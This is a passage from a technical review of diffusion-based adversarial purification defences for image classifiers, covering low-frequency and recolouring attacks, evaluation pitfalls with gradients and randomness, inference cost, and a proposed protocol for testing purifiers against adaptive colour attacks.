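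Researchers also disagree about what the defended classifier is. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, in *Stochastic Security* (2020), define it as the average of the classifier's scores over all possible purifications, which is a deterministic function even though each purification is random. They count an attack as successful only if it fools an average over enough runs to approximate that function. DiffPure, as Nie and colleagues describe it, purifies once and uses the result. Liu and colleagues point out that averaging could smooth the classifier's response, whereas a single noisy run does not. An attack can therefore fail by the standard of *Stochastic Security* and still fool a deployed system that purifies once.

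Scoring on a single run can also weaken the attack itself. AutoAttack runs several attacks on each image and keeps a candidate as soon as it is misclassified once. With a random purifier, that candidate may be a weak attack, or even the unaltered photograph, misclassified only because of the noise in that run. When the tester later scores it with new noise, the system often classifies it correctly. Liu and colleagues changed AutoAttack to run each candidate 20 times and keep the one with the lowest accuracy. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 62.11% to 56.25%, close to the 55.96% they had measured with PGD, and the DDPM version's fell from 57.81% to 46.88%. The flaw was in the version of AutoAttack intended for random defenses, which may explain why Nie and colleagues sometimes got a stronger attack from the version for deterministic ones.

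Noisy gradients don't hinder a transfer attack that uses ready-made recoloured images. Submitting the same image repeatedly could strengthen the attack, because the label given to a ColorFool image near the decision boundary after purification may change from run to run. An attacker can send the same file ten times without further optimisation.

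## How do purifiers fare when larger or smoother changes are optimized through them?

DiffPure's original tests included one attack without an Lp budget, StAdv, which bends the image slightly. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50 classifier, t* = 0.125 and a bound of 0.05 on the flow, Nie and colleagues measured 55.0% robust accuracy. They took the figures for adversarially trained classifiers from earlier publications:

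| System | No attack | L∞ (8/255) | L2 (1.0) | StAdv (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 88.2% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 55.0% |
| Trained on L∞ attacks | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| Trained on L2 attacks | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Trained on StAdv | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |
| PAT-self, meant for unseen attacks | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% |

DiffPure leads in every column, but its lead over the classifier trained on StAdv is about one percentage point, less than the sampling error of a 512-image test. StAdv was the most damaging of the three attacks on DiffPure. It fooled the system on about 38% of the images that the system would otherwise have classified correctly, compared with about 20% for each of the other two attacks.

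DiffPure's 55.0% robust accuracy against StAdv was also measured with adjoint gradients, which later work found unreliable. If the true figure is 6 points lower, DiffPure falls clearly behind the classifier trained on StAdv.

Kassis and colleagues repeated StAdv with exact gradients against purifiers that use a majority vote, and report that it could defeat every system they tried on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But they give no accuracy figures and used the attack's default settings, so there is no corrected number to replace the 55.0%. On ImageNet, the attack had to move pixels so far that the photographs looked badly distorted, and with gentler settings it stopped converging. The same distortion is hard to see in CIFAR-10 images because they are so small and blurry.

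### A low-frequency attack

The visible damage led Kassis and colleagues to replace StAdv with a different attack. They argue that ordinary attacks are badly suited to purifiers because they change single pixels sharply relative to their neighbours. Large changes of this kind look wrong, and the purifier's noise easily hides small ones. A change that neighbouring pixels share can be larger before anyone notices it, and it survives the noise better. To make such changes, Kassis and colleagues adapted UnMarker, an attack that removes watermarks from images.

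The attacker adjusts two things. One is δ, a change added directly to the pixel values. The other is a chain of filters through which the altered image then passes. An ordinary blur replaces every pixel with the same weighted average of its neighbours. In this attack every pixel has its own weights, so the attacker can smear one spot and leave the next one alone. The output of a filter at pixel (i, j) is

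Σ K(u,v) · C(u,v) · x(i+u, j+v) / Σ K(u,v) · C(u,v)

where both sums run over a small window around the pixel. The attack learns the weights K. The weights C come from the image itself and shrink for neighbours whose colour differs strongly from the pixel's own, which protects edges. On CIFAR-10 the chain has four filters, with windows of 5, 7, 5 and 3 pixels on a side.

Instead of an Lp norm, the attack uses LPIPS, a distance that compares two images by their features in a neural network and tracks human judgements of similarity. With F for the chain of filters, the attacked image is x_a = F(x + δ), and the attack minimises

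m(x_a) + c · max(0, LPIPS(x, x_a) − 0.05)

Here m is the classifier's margin for the correct class, measured after purification. When the distance is below 0.05, the second term is zero and the attack optimizes only m. Above 0.05, the second term dominates because c is so large (10⁸ on CIFAR-10 and 10⁴ on ImageNet), and the next updates reduce the distance.

The attack starts from δ = 0 and filters that change nothing. It purifies a batch of copies, computes the exact gradient through all of them, and updates δ and the filter weights. It stops as soon as a majority of the copies are misclassified and the distance is within the limit.

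### What the attack did to DiffPure

Kassis and colleagues tested the attack on 256 images per dataset. The defender took a majority vote over 128 purified copies on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. AutoAttack, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, faced the same votes:

| Purifier and classifier | No attack | AutoAttack | Low-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DiffPure, WRN-70-16 | 92.19% | 47.72% | 3.13% |
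| CIFAR-10, GDMP, WRN-70-16 | 92.19% | 32.81% | 0.39% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, WRN-50-2 | 77.02% | 29.69% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, DiffPure, DeiT-S | 77.34% | 32.81% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, GDMP, DeiT-S | 75.00% | 32.83% | 0.39% |

On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept the right label for 8 of the 256 images. With an adversarially trained classifier in place of the ordinary one, it kept the right label for only 2, a robust accuracy of 0.78%.

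The low-frequency attack makes smoother changes than AutoAttack, and it can also make larger ones because it has no pixel budget. The table can't show how much of the difference in results comes from smoothness and how much from size.

Stopping at the first success may also make the attack look stronger than it is on ImageNet. If an attacked photograph still gets the right label in 70% of purification runs, the chance that at least five of eight copies are wrong is about 6%, but this will almost certainly happen at least once in 100 votes with fresh noise. If the reported accuracy uses the vote at which the attack stopped, it counts as errors some photographs that would be classified correctly in a new vote. With 128 copies, a wrong majority almost never occurs by chance in this way, so the CIFAR-10 results are more reliable. Chance can't explain the whole ImageNet result, since AutoAttack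 also stopped at its first success and still left about 30% of the images correctly classified.

A second group has since found the same collapse in accuracy. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) tested the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 against DiffPure with a different family of diffusion model (EDM), and against a purifier that denoises in a single step. Accuracy fell to 0.0% with both purifiers. The tests used 64 images, 20 random runs per gradient and 100 attack steps, and the results were averaged over three trials. Zero accuracy on 64 images is compatible with a true accuracy of up to about 5%, so the result is consistent with the earlier 2.73% for the same classifier, WRN-28-10.

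By contrast, purification undid nearly all the damage from the spectral attacks in *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models*. Those changes were partly smooth but faint, and the attacker apparently computed them without the purifier. A smooth change seems to be dangerous only if it is large or optimised through the purifier, and the low-frequency attack meets both conditions.

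### How close is this to recolouring?

None of the experiments described so far optimises a recolouring, a texture change or an attribute edit through a diffusion purifier. The low-frequency attack comes closest, and its parameters can produce a recolouring. If δ adds the same tint to a whole region, the filters leave that tint unchanged because their weights sum to one. The filters can't tint an evenly coloured region by themselves, because averaging equal values gives the same value.

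In practice, the attack probably does something between recolouring and blurring. On CIFAR-10, each pixel's value after all four filters can depend on a window of at most 17 by 17 pixels, about half the width of the image, so the filters spread changes over patches rather than the whole image. In the Gaussian model, most of a patch-sized change survives light purification, which fits the results.

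A semantic attack may make changes that people notice, such as turning a red car blue. Kassis and colleagues want images that look untouched, and they take their 0.05 limit from earlier work on watermarks instead of asking people about these images. Recolouring the car would probably exceed that limit by a wide margin. The low-frequency attack therefore succeeds under a stricter limit on visible change, which suggests that recolourings optimised through DiffPure would also do well.

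But a recolouring also has far fewer values to optimise. If the three colour channels share their filters, the low-frequency attack on a 32-by-32 image adjusts about 110,000 filter weights and 3,072 values of δ, compared with two values for a uniform hue and saturation shift. With so many values to adjust, an attacker can search for small weaknesses in the diffusion model that no hue shift could reach, so the near-zero accuracies don't reliably predict how purifiers will fare against simple colour attacks. Richer colour attacks, such as Natural Color Fool, give the attacker a better starting point. Natural Color Fool's ready-made images often fool purified classifiers, and an attacker who optimises from one of them can keep it if the search finds nothing better.

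A modified purifier might hold up better than DiffPure, but Pei and colleagues' FreqPure is unlikely to, because it restores low frequencies from the input image. Other purifiers are trained on attacks or optimise each image separately.

### Purifiers trained on attacked images

ADBM, by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes DiffPure's diffusion model on attacked images. Each training step picks a noise level and a noise pattern z. With both held fixed, three steps of PGD search for a perturbation ε_a, within 8/255 in the L∞ norm, that misleads the classifier after a one-step reconstruction. The network then learns to predict z plus a scaled ε_a, so subtracting its prediction should remove the attacker's change along with the noise. The classifier is unchanged, and fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

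ADBM has a stronger theoretical guarantee than DiffPure's distance bound. Li and colleagues prove that, with a single denoising step, the expected squared distance between ADBM's purified image and the clean image is at most the training loss times a constant (about 12 at t* = 0.1), so zero loss would mean perfect purification.

ADBM's guarantee covers the kind of perturbation it was trained on, and would be hard to extend to colour changes. A photo of a red car recoloured blue can look almost identical to a photo of a car that was always blue. No network can turn the first car red and leave the second blue, so the training loss couldn't reach zero on such pairs. Training on recoloured images might still help the classifier by teaching the network to restore other details, but ADBM isn't trained on them.

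ADBM's gains on unseen attacks are modest. Li and colleagues tested ADBM and DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same exact-gradient PGD attack. Robust accuracy was 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure under the L∞ attack ADBM had trained for. Under unseen attacks, ADBM raised accuracy from 44.3% to 49.6% for L1 and from 60.8% to 63.3% for L2. The figures vary by about 2 points between runs, so the L2 gain could be due to chance. Clean accuracy fell from 92.5% to 91.9%.

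ADBM's developers also tried attacks beyond Lp norms, including patches and diffusion-based attacks, and report that ADBM generalised better than DiffPure and adversarial training. Those attackers had no access to the purifier, so the results don't show how ADBM would do under an unrestricted attack optimised through the purifier. All of these are the developers' own tests. Wesego and Rooshenas list the two purifiers in the opposite order under BPDA, with DiffPure at 81.40% and ADBM at 70.51%. But it isn't clear who ran the ADBM test, and BPDA is a poor guide to diffusion purifiers.

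AToP, by Lin and colleagues, applies adversarial training to purifiers more generally. Li and colleagues report that Lin and colleagues say the method is ineffective for diffusion models, so it offers little evidence about diffusion purification.

MimicDiffusion changes the process more radically by generating the output from pure noise and using the received image only as guidance. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was over 92%, but Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had left out the gradients that pass through the guidance. When they included these gradients, AutoAttack cut accuracy to 25.78% under a majority vote over 128 copies, lower than for DiffPure or GDMP. They didn't run the low-frequency attack on MimicDiffusion.

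### Purifiers that optimise each image

The highest reported scores under the low-frequency attack belong to a different type of purifier, which treats the received image as a starting point and improves it in a few optimisation steps. TARO, by Wesego and Rooshenas, adds noise to the current image at two levels and denoises both versions. The lightly noised version gives an estimate u_f with more of the original detail, and the heavily noised one gives a smoother estimate u_c that should contain less of the attack. TARO combines them into a target,

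u_c + γ (u_f − u_c)

and moves the image towards it, then repeats with new noise. When γ is above 1, the target goes beyond u_f and exaggerates the detail that separates the two estimates. In an L∞ test the best value was 1.5.

AAOpt, an earlier method by the same two researchers, uses one noise level at a time but adds a second network trained on perturbations from known attacks. That network estimates whether the difference between the received image and the current estimate looks like an attacker's perturbation. TARO-2-AA combines both ideas.

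| Purifier | Low-frequency attack optimised on this purifier | Attack made on DiffPure, then transferred |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure with EDM | 0.0% | not a transfer (0.0%) |
| AAOpt | 85.41% | 93.2% |
| TARO-2-AA | 90.10% | 94.7% |

The transferred images barely lowered the accuracy of AAOpt or TARO-2-AA, which is usually 91% to 93% on unattacked images. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the low-frequency attack, that a smooth change passes through any purifier and misleads the classifier. Their effect seems to depend on how DiffPure in particular responds to them, which fits the view of Kassis and colleagues that gradient attacks exploit the diffusion process itself.

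The directly optimised attack is the harder test, and its results need more caution. Wesego and Rooshenas developed both defenses and tested them themselves, using only 64 images at a time. They also don't say whether the low-frequency attack computed gradients through the whole optimisation loop.

Their own analysis shows why that matters. If each purification step moves the image z by a step size η against the gradient of some loss ℓ, the derivative of that step is

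I − η ∇²ℓ(z)

where I is the identity matrix and ∇²ℓ contains the second derivatives of the loss. Common software leaves the second derivatives out unless the programmer asks for them. Only the identity remains, so the attacker is back to BPDA. Wesego and Rooshenas found this error in the published evaluation of CLIPure, another purifier that optimises each image. Two versions had reported robust accuracies of 91.1% and 88.0%, and both fell to 0.0% once the attack used the complete gradient.

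TARO's developers tested their method twice, both times with Lp-bounded attacks. TARO normally treats its target as fixed during each step, which could block the attacker's gradient. In one test, removing that feature lowered TARO-2-AA's accuracy only from 86.91% to 85.86%. However, this test appears to use their main L∞ attack, which approximates the many purification steps with one.

The other check used AutoAttack with gradients through the full process, on 128 images. Accuracy was 87.50% for TARO-2-AA and 85.54% for AAOpt. Plain TARO-2, which lacks the network trained on perturbations, fell to 71.09%, compared with 88.27% under the approximate attack. These results make it less likely that a simple gradient error explains the robustness of TARO-2-AA and AAOpt. A stronger attack might still lower their accuracy, because AutoAttack can overstate a diffusion purifier's robustness even with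 good gradients.

The low-frequency test doesn't include plain TARO-2. It was weaker under L2 attacks, at 69.21%. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute this to smoother distortions that spread over more of the image. Penalising disagreement between the two estimates raised the result to 88.99%. So the basic method may have trouble with smooth changes, and the 90.10% may depend on the network trained on perturbations. That network would be less useful against recolourings if its training attacks included none.

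Another of their experiments tested CIFAR-10 images with common types of damage and no attacker. TARO-2 raised the accuracy of WRN-70-16 from 45.6% to 92.0% under Gaussian noise, but lowered it from 93.8% to 91.3% on images with altered brightness, which is a smooth change.

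## What does purification cost at inference?

An undefended classifier labels a CIFAR-10 image in 0.055 seconds on an NVIDIA V100, a data-centre graphics processor. When Nie and colleagues put DiffPure in front of the classifier at t* = 0.1, this took 10.56 seconds, about 190 times as long. On ImageNet at t* = 0.15, the time rose from 0.062 to 17.14 seconds, a factor of 276. They consider the method too slow for real-time tasks.

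| Noise level t* | Denoising steps | CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 0 | 0.055 s | 0.062 s |
| 0.05 | 50 | 5.12 s | 5.58 s |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10.56 s | 11.13 s |
| 0.15 | 150 | 15.36 s | 17.14 s |

Purification time grows in proportion to t* because the solver moves from t* back to zero in steps of 0.001, and each step needs one pass through the diffusion network (a network evaluation). Adding the noise takes a single operation at any t*, and the classifier runs only once. Each diffusion pass takes about 0.1 seconds on ImageNet and needs the previous pass's output, so a second processor can't shorten the run. At that rate, the celebrity portraits that Nie and colleagues purified at t* = 0.5, which need 500 passes, would take nearly a minute each.

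Running time depends on the hardware and software. On an RTX 3090, a consumer card, Li and colleagues measured 4.42 seconds for 100 steps on CIFAR-10, less than half the V100 time, although their classifier was larger. Both runs used 100 network evaluations, so the number of evaluations is a better unit for comparing defenses, though it doesn't account for differences in the size of the diffusion network.

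These times are for one image at a time. An ImageNet pass takes hardly longer than a CIFAR-10 pass, even though the image has about 64 times as many pixels, so a single small image probably leaves most of the processor idle. A defender who can collect images and purify them in batches should need much less processing time per image.

### The price of stronger settings

The gradual-noise purifier of Lee and Kim uses 4,700 network evaluations per image on CIFAR-10. It runs four rounds of 30 denoising steps, two of 50 and two of 125, then repeats this 470-step sequence ten times and combines the results. On ImageNet, the last two rounds have 200 steps each, which raises the total to 6,200.

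The times below assume the V100's rate on CIFAR-10 and no batching. Only the first is a measurement.

| Defense on CIFAR-10 | Network evaluations | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, t* = 0.1 | 100 | 10.6 seconds |
| GDMP, four rounds of 36 steps | 144 | 15 seconds |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 470 | 49 seconds |
| Lee and Kim, ten runs | 4,700 | 8 minutes |
| DiffPure with a vote over 128 copies | 12,800 | 22 minutes |

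Repeated runs are independent, so a defender with enough processors could finish Lee and Kim's ten runs in about the time one takes. The 470 steps within a run would still take most of a minute.

Lee and Kim's defense uses 47 times as much computation as DiffPure and gains about 9 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (55.82% against 46.84%, with WRN-28-10). On ImageNet it gains about 3 points. Some of the CIFAR-10 gain may come from a weaker attack, because the attack relies on a surrogate that imitates the defense in fewer steps. The most effective surrogate for the 470-step defense had three rounds and seven steps in all, and DiffPure's measured robust accuracy rose 16 points when Lee and Kim cut its surrogate from 20 steps to four. A 20-step surrogate was no more effective against Lee and Kim's defense, which is somewhat reassuring, but 20 steps are still a rough imitation of 470.

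Extra purification rounds also lower accuracy on clean images. In a smaller ImageNet test by Lee and Kim, a second round lowered clean accuracy from 64.80% to 59.06% while raising robust accuracy from 19.84% to 25.00%.

### Fewer steps

The obvious way to save time is to take larger steps. Whether this works depends on the sampler, as Li and colleagues found when they shortened DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and attacked each version with exact gradients:

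| Denoising steps | DDPM, no attack | DDIM, no attack | DDPM, attacked | DDIM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.49% | 93.50% | 45.83% | 41.21% |
| 10 | 84.77% | 92.18% | 41.02% | 41.02% |
| 5 | 68.75% | 92.38% | 31.25% | 42.16% |
| 2 | 29.10% | 91.79% | not reported | 41.02% |
| 1 | 17.58% | 91.80% | not reported | 41.41% |

DDIM needs only one step and takes 0.060 seconds per image, compared with 4.42 seconds for the original 100-step DDPM. Its robust accuracy is about 4 points lower, but its clean accuracy is slightly higher.

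Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the fresh noise that DDPM adds during denoising. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If a solver goes from t* = 0.1 to 0 in one step of the reverse equation, it adds noise with a standard deviation of √(β(0.1) · 0.1), or 0.46. That is more than the 0.32 added at the start of purification, and no later step removes it. With five steps, the last one still leaves noise of about 13 levels out of 255, and with 100 steps it leaves just over one. The collapse therefore depends partly on implementation. In the version of DDPM that Lee and Kim describe, the final step adds no noise, so a one-step run is identical to DDIM.

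When the number of steps is fixed, running time doesn't depend on t*, so a defender can add more noise without slowing inference, but this lowers clean accuracy. With five DDIM steps, Li and colleagues found that raising t* from 0.1 to 0.15 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.38% to 87.89%.

ADBM, a fine-tuned version of DiffPure, uses the same network and sampler, so it takes the same time to run. The next table comes from a separate set of runs, so DiffPure's figures differ slightly from those above.

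| Steps | Time on an RTX 3090 | DiffPure, no attack | DiffPure, attacked | ADBM, no attack | ADBM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.248 s | 92.5% | 42.2% | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| 2 | 0.099 s | 92.3% | 42.7% | 91.9% | 47.7% |
| 1 | 0.060 s | 92.3% | 43.0% | 91.5% | 45.7% |

One-step ADBM is therefore about as robust as the original DiffPure and more than 70 times faster. The fine-tuning is a one-off cost.

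### Better solvers and one-step networks

*Purify++* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) combines a newer diffusion model (EDM) with a more accurate solver and an adjustable amount of randomness. (This is a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied random sampling.) The solver, Heun's method, takes a trial step, evaluates the network again where that step ends, and averages the two directions, so each step needs two network evaluations.

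Purify++ lost little accuracy when the number of evaluations was cut from 120 to 16. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 92.81% to 91.72%, and accuracy on PGD images made against the classifier without purification fell from 89.06% to 88.07%. The paper doesn't report times in seconds.

Heun's method, the more accurate solver, was unnecessary for classification. At the coarsest setting, the simpler Euler method generated much worse images from pure noise, with an FID of 22.4 against 3.7 for Heun's (lower is better). As a purifier, though, it reached 88.04% accuracy, against 88.07% for Heun's. Zhang, Luo and Zhang suggest that errors build up less because purification starts from a lightly noised photograph. Since the Euler method evaluates the network once per step, eight evaluations should be enough.

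The strongest attack in the Purify++ paper's tests was BPDA with EOT, under which Purify++ kept 83.33% accuracy. Li and colleagues later attacked it with exact gradients and a larger classifier, and its accuracy was 43.75%, about the same as DiffPure with one DDIM step.

Developers can also distil a diffusion model, for example into a consistency model, by training a network to do in one pass what the original does in many. At t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, this can bring little improvement, because an ordinary diffusion model with one DDIM step is already within 2 points of the 100-step version on clean images. Distillation could help more under heavy noise. A single DDIM step approximates the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and with more noise, these images differ more and their average is blurrier. Speed alone won't make a distilled purifier robust. In tests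 by Wesego and Rooshenas, the low-frequency attack reduced a single-step purifier's accuracy to zero.

### Short purifiers are easier to attack and to test

A five-step purifier fits in memory, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient with ordinary backpropagation. According to Li and colleagues, their attack then takes about as much compute as the standard AutoAttack benchmark. This helps real attackers, but it also means testers have no reason to use an approximate gradient.

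Shortening the purifier probably sacrifices little real protection. Under the same exact-gradient attack, DDIM's robustness stayed between 41% and 43% at every length from one step to 100. Li and colleagues conclude that extra steps mainly increase the computation an attack needs, which a patient attacker can still carry out. Lee and Kim found that more steps improved robustness, more so for DDPM than for DDIM. In one of their experiments, however, the attacker's surrogate stayed at five steps while the defense grew longer, so the attack matched the defense less closely as robustness rose.

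A short purifier's measured robustness is trustworthy only if the attack uses the exact gradient. ADP, a purifier by Yoon and colleagues that predates DiffPure, moves the image along the score function in at most eight steps, but they still tested it with BPDA, which approximates the gradient. Lee and Kim measured ADP's robust accuracy at 66.91% under BPDA and 33.48% with exact gradients.

### The loss of clean accuracy

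Faster sampling has made the delay small, but purification still causes errors on ordinary images. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier was right on 97.02% of clean images without a purifier and 92.5% with DiffPure at five steps, so its error rate rose to two and a half times the original. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 93.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images, it fell from 69.49% to 59.6% with ADBM.

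The defended system makes these errors whether or not anyone attacks it. Suppose an attack always fools the bare CIFAR-10 classifier and leaves five-step DiffPure with 42.2% accuracy. Purifying every image lowers total errors only if at least about one incoming image in ten is an attack. Against transfer attacks, where Li and colleagues measured 90.16% accuracy, the break-even point is about one in twenty. If attacks are rarer than this, a defender may still accept the extra errors if a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

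Adversarial training avoids the delay, and its clean accuracy can be just as good. The best adversarially trained classifier in Li and colleagues' comparison had 93.25% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 70.72% under the L∞ attack it was trained against. Earlier tests showed that adversarially trained classifiers are weak against attacks they weren't trained on.

### Speed-ups and semantic attacks

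Of the faster purifiers above, only five-step DiffPure and five-step ADBM have published results on a recolouring attack. Li and colleagues tested both against Natural Color Fool on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attack had no access to the purifier.

| Defense on ImageNet-100 | No attack | Natural Color Fool | DiffAttack (Chen et al.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, five steps | 77.3% | 30.1% | 39.8% |
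| ADBM, five steps | 79.5% | 33.9% | 42.8% |

After correction for errors on clean images, the recolouring fooled DiffPure on about 61% of the images it would otherwise have classified correctly, and ADBM on 57%. An adversarially trained classifier did far worse, with 3.8% accuracy. Li and colleagues didn't run the 100-step version on the same images, so the effect of the speed-up on robustness to recolouring is unknown.

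The Gaussian model predicts that the number of steps makes almost no difference to a tint. Its formula for the surviving share describes the average output of a perfect denoiser, which a single DDIM step approximates, so 99.9% of a shift in overall brightness still survives at t* = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image. Extra rounds barely help either, since by the same formula 99.5% of the shift would survive all eight rounds of Lee and Kim's defense on average. Repeating those eight rounds ten times would leave that average unchanged.

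## How should a purifier be tested against an adaptive colour or attribute attack?

No published protocol appears to cover this case, so the design below is a proposal. Steps with a named source come from general guidance on testing defences, and the other steps are new and untested.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* covers 13 defenses. Their developers had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, but stronger attacks defeated every one. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined nine defenses that adjust the image or the network for each input, and found all nine less robust than reported. Both research groups say that testers must fit the attack to each defense, so a fixed recipe can only be a starting point.

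### Stating what the attacker can do

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask testers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities before the test. Here the attacker succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. The attacker knows the purifier and classifier networks, the noise level and the sampler, but can't predict the random draws. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep fresh randomness secret, but not its design. The attacker may only recolour the photograph, up to a stated limit, and people must still see the original class.

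A successful colour or attribute attack doesn't refute a claim of robustness to L∞ noise. Carlini and colleagues consider attacks outside a defence's stated limits useful research, but don't count them as breaking the defence.

### A colour map with few parameters

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, describe a suitable map, ReColorAdv, which gives all pixels of one colour the same new colour. The attacker lays a three-dimensional grid over the space of colours and chooses a displacement θ_j for each grid point. A colour c between grid points moves by a weighted average of the displacements at the eight corners around it:

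f(c) = c + Σ_j w_j(c) · θ_j

The weights w_j are never negative and sum to one. They depend only on the original colour, so the gradient with respect to the displacements is easy to compute.

Laidlaw and Feizi recommend the CIELUV colour space, where equal distances look roughly equal to people. It has one lightness channel and two colour channels. In one of their examples, the same attack in RGB left bright green artefacts. They cap the displacement in each channel, and they penalise differences in displacement between neighbouring grid points so that similar colours move together. Their attack cut an undefended ResNet-32's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.0%.

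A grid of four points per channel would be enough for a first test of a purifier. If lightness stays fixed, the attacker controls two numbers at each of the 64 grid points, or 128 in total, compared with 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image. This leaves little room to hide fine noise in the recolouring. Testers could limit the displacement at every grid point to a radius r in the u–v plane, √(Δu² + Δv²) ≤ r. Averaging between grid points can't lengthen a displacement, so no pixel's colour moves further than r. Testers should repeat the attack at several values of r and report accuracy at each. A second version could also let the attacker change lightness, which would be necessary against a purifier that converts images to grey.

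At each update, the attacker recolours the photograph, purifies it 20 times with fresh noise, and averages the gradients of the classifier's margin for the correct class. Laidlaw and Feizi's loss stops moving the image past the decision boundary once the label changes. Against a random purifier, the attack should keep moving it further, because an image that barely crosses the boundary in one run may be classified correctly in the next.

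### Checking that people still see the same class

The usual small pixel budget is based on the assumption that a small change can't alter the true class. That assumption may not hold for a colour limit large enough to be worth testing. A blue car is still a car, but a recoloured bird may look like a different species.

In the proposed check, five people view the unpurified image from each successful attack and choose a class or "none of these". Unaltered photographs are mixed in to measure how often people make mistakes anyway. The attack counts only if at least three of the five choose the original class. If each person is independently right 90% of the time, the majority is right 99% of the time. For ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes few people know, a yes-or-no question with reference photographs would work better.

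An image that fails the check should count as a failed attack and stay in the sample. If testers removed it, each measurement would cover a different set of photographs. The same people could also look at the purified versions to find cases where the purifier changed the object into something else.

### Six measurements and the gaps between them

Testers should first measure the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean photographs and under a colour attack aimed at it. If the attack can't fool the undefended classifier, its failure against the purified system is little evidence that the purifier works. Testers should then measure the purified system's accuracy on clean photographs, randomly recoloured photographs, images from the attack on the undefended classifier (the transferred attack), and images from an attack optimised through the purifier.

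| Accuracy falls from | to | What the fall measures |
|---|---|---|
| Bare classifier, clean photographs | Purified clean photographs | Errors that the purifier causes by itself |
| Purified clean photographs | Purified random recolouring | Sensitivity to unusual colours when nobody is attacking |
| Purified random recolouring | Purified transferred attack | What the attacker gains by knowing the classifier |
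| Purified transferred attack | Purified adaptive attack | What the attacker gains by also knowing the purifier |

The random recolouring has to be as strong as the attack. Random displacements within the same limit would usually be weaker, because an attacker tends to push displacements to the limit. A better control takes the attacker's own map and turns all its displacements by one random angle in the u–v plane. Every colour then moves as far as before and similar colours still move together, but the direction no longer depends on the classifier. (Colours that leave the displayable range need clipping, which can shorten some changes.)

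A transfer test should use full-strength attack images, including those that failed to fool the bare classifier. By default, AutoAttack returns the unaltered photograph when it fails. Croce and colleagues found that SODEF, the defense built on a differential equation, scored 60.9% on transferred AutoAttack images. It scored 52.2% on images from a PGD-type attack that kept increasing the error, below the 53.9% of its underlying classifier. ColorFool is also a weak transfer test because it stops at the first wrong label instead of increasing the error further.

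Comparing the bare classifier under its own attack with the purified system under the adaptive attack shows whether purification helps at all. Croce and colleagues did this for AID-purifier, which adjusts an image until a second network no longer classifies it as attacked. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained classifier alone had 49.3% accuracy. With AID-purifier, accuracy was 56.0% under transferred attacks and 43.8% under direct ones. Testing only with transferred attacks would therefore have shown a gain of 6.7 points, although the defense lowered accuracy by 5.5 points under direct attacks.

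A small gap in accuracy between the transferred and adaptive attacks is harder to interpret, because the purifier may have no further weakness to exploit or the adaptive attack may have failed. If accuracy is higher under the adaptive attack, that attack has failed, since the attacker could have sent the transferred image instead. Starting a second adaptive run from the transferred colour map guards against this failure.

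### Checking the gradients

Because a colour attack has so few parameters, testers can check its gradient directly. They hold the purifier's noise fixed, nudge one colour parameter, run the system again and compare the change in the margin with the change predicted from the gradient. This takes two purifications per parameter.

In *Keep It Real*, a study of image compression as a defence, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) used another check, replacing the gradient through one compression model with a random vector. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy after 400 updates was 78.74% with random vectors and 79.18% with the real gradients, so the real gradients did not help the attack. An attack through a substitute network cut accuracy to 0.02%, which showed that the model was not robust.

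Testers should also vary the number of attack updates. Against a different compression model, Räber and colleagues measured 24.36% accuracy after 10 updates, 8.86% after 100 and 6.46% after 400. If accuracy is still falling at 200 updates, testers should run the attack for longer.

The colour map can also be searched without gradients. Shifting every colour by the same amount in u and v takes only two numbers, and the grid can reproduce any such shift exactly. Testers could try 36 directions at ten strengths, purify each result once, and repeat the ten settings with the lowest margins 20 times each. The gradient attack could have chosen any of these shifts, so it has failed on every photograph where the search does clearly better. Croce and colleagues also used a gradient-free attack to expose a defence whose developers had reported 79.2% robust accuracy. The attack, RayS, uses only the output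 labels, and it reduced robust accuracy to 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the defence.

The 2020 survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* repeats Carlini and colleagues' advice to start a random search with large changes and tighten the limit after each success. This would also show the smallest shift that fools the system.

A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it covers only uniform shifts and noise can hide a successful attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise* (2018), for instance, a gradient-free attack that follows the decision boundary did poorly against a randomised classifier. Comparing margins averaged over several runs should reduce the effect of noise.

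### Attribute edits made by a generator

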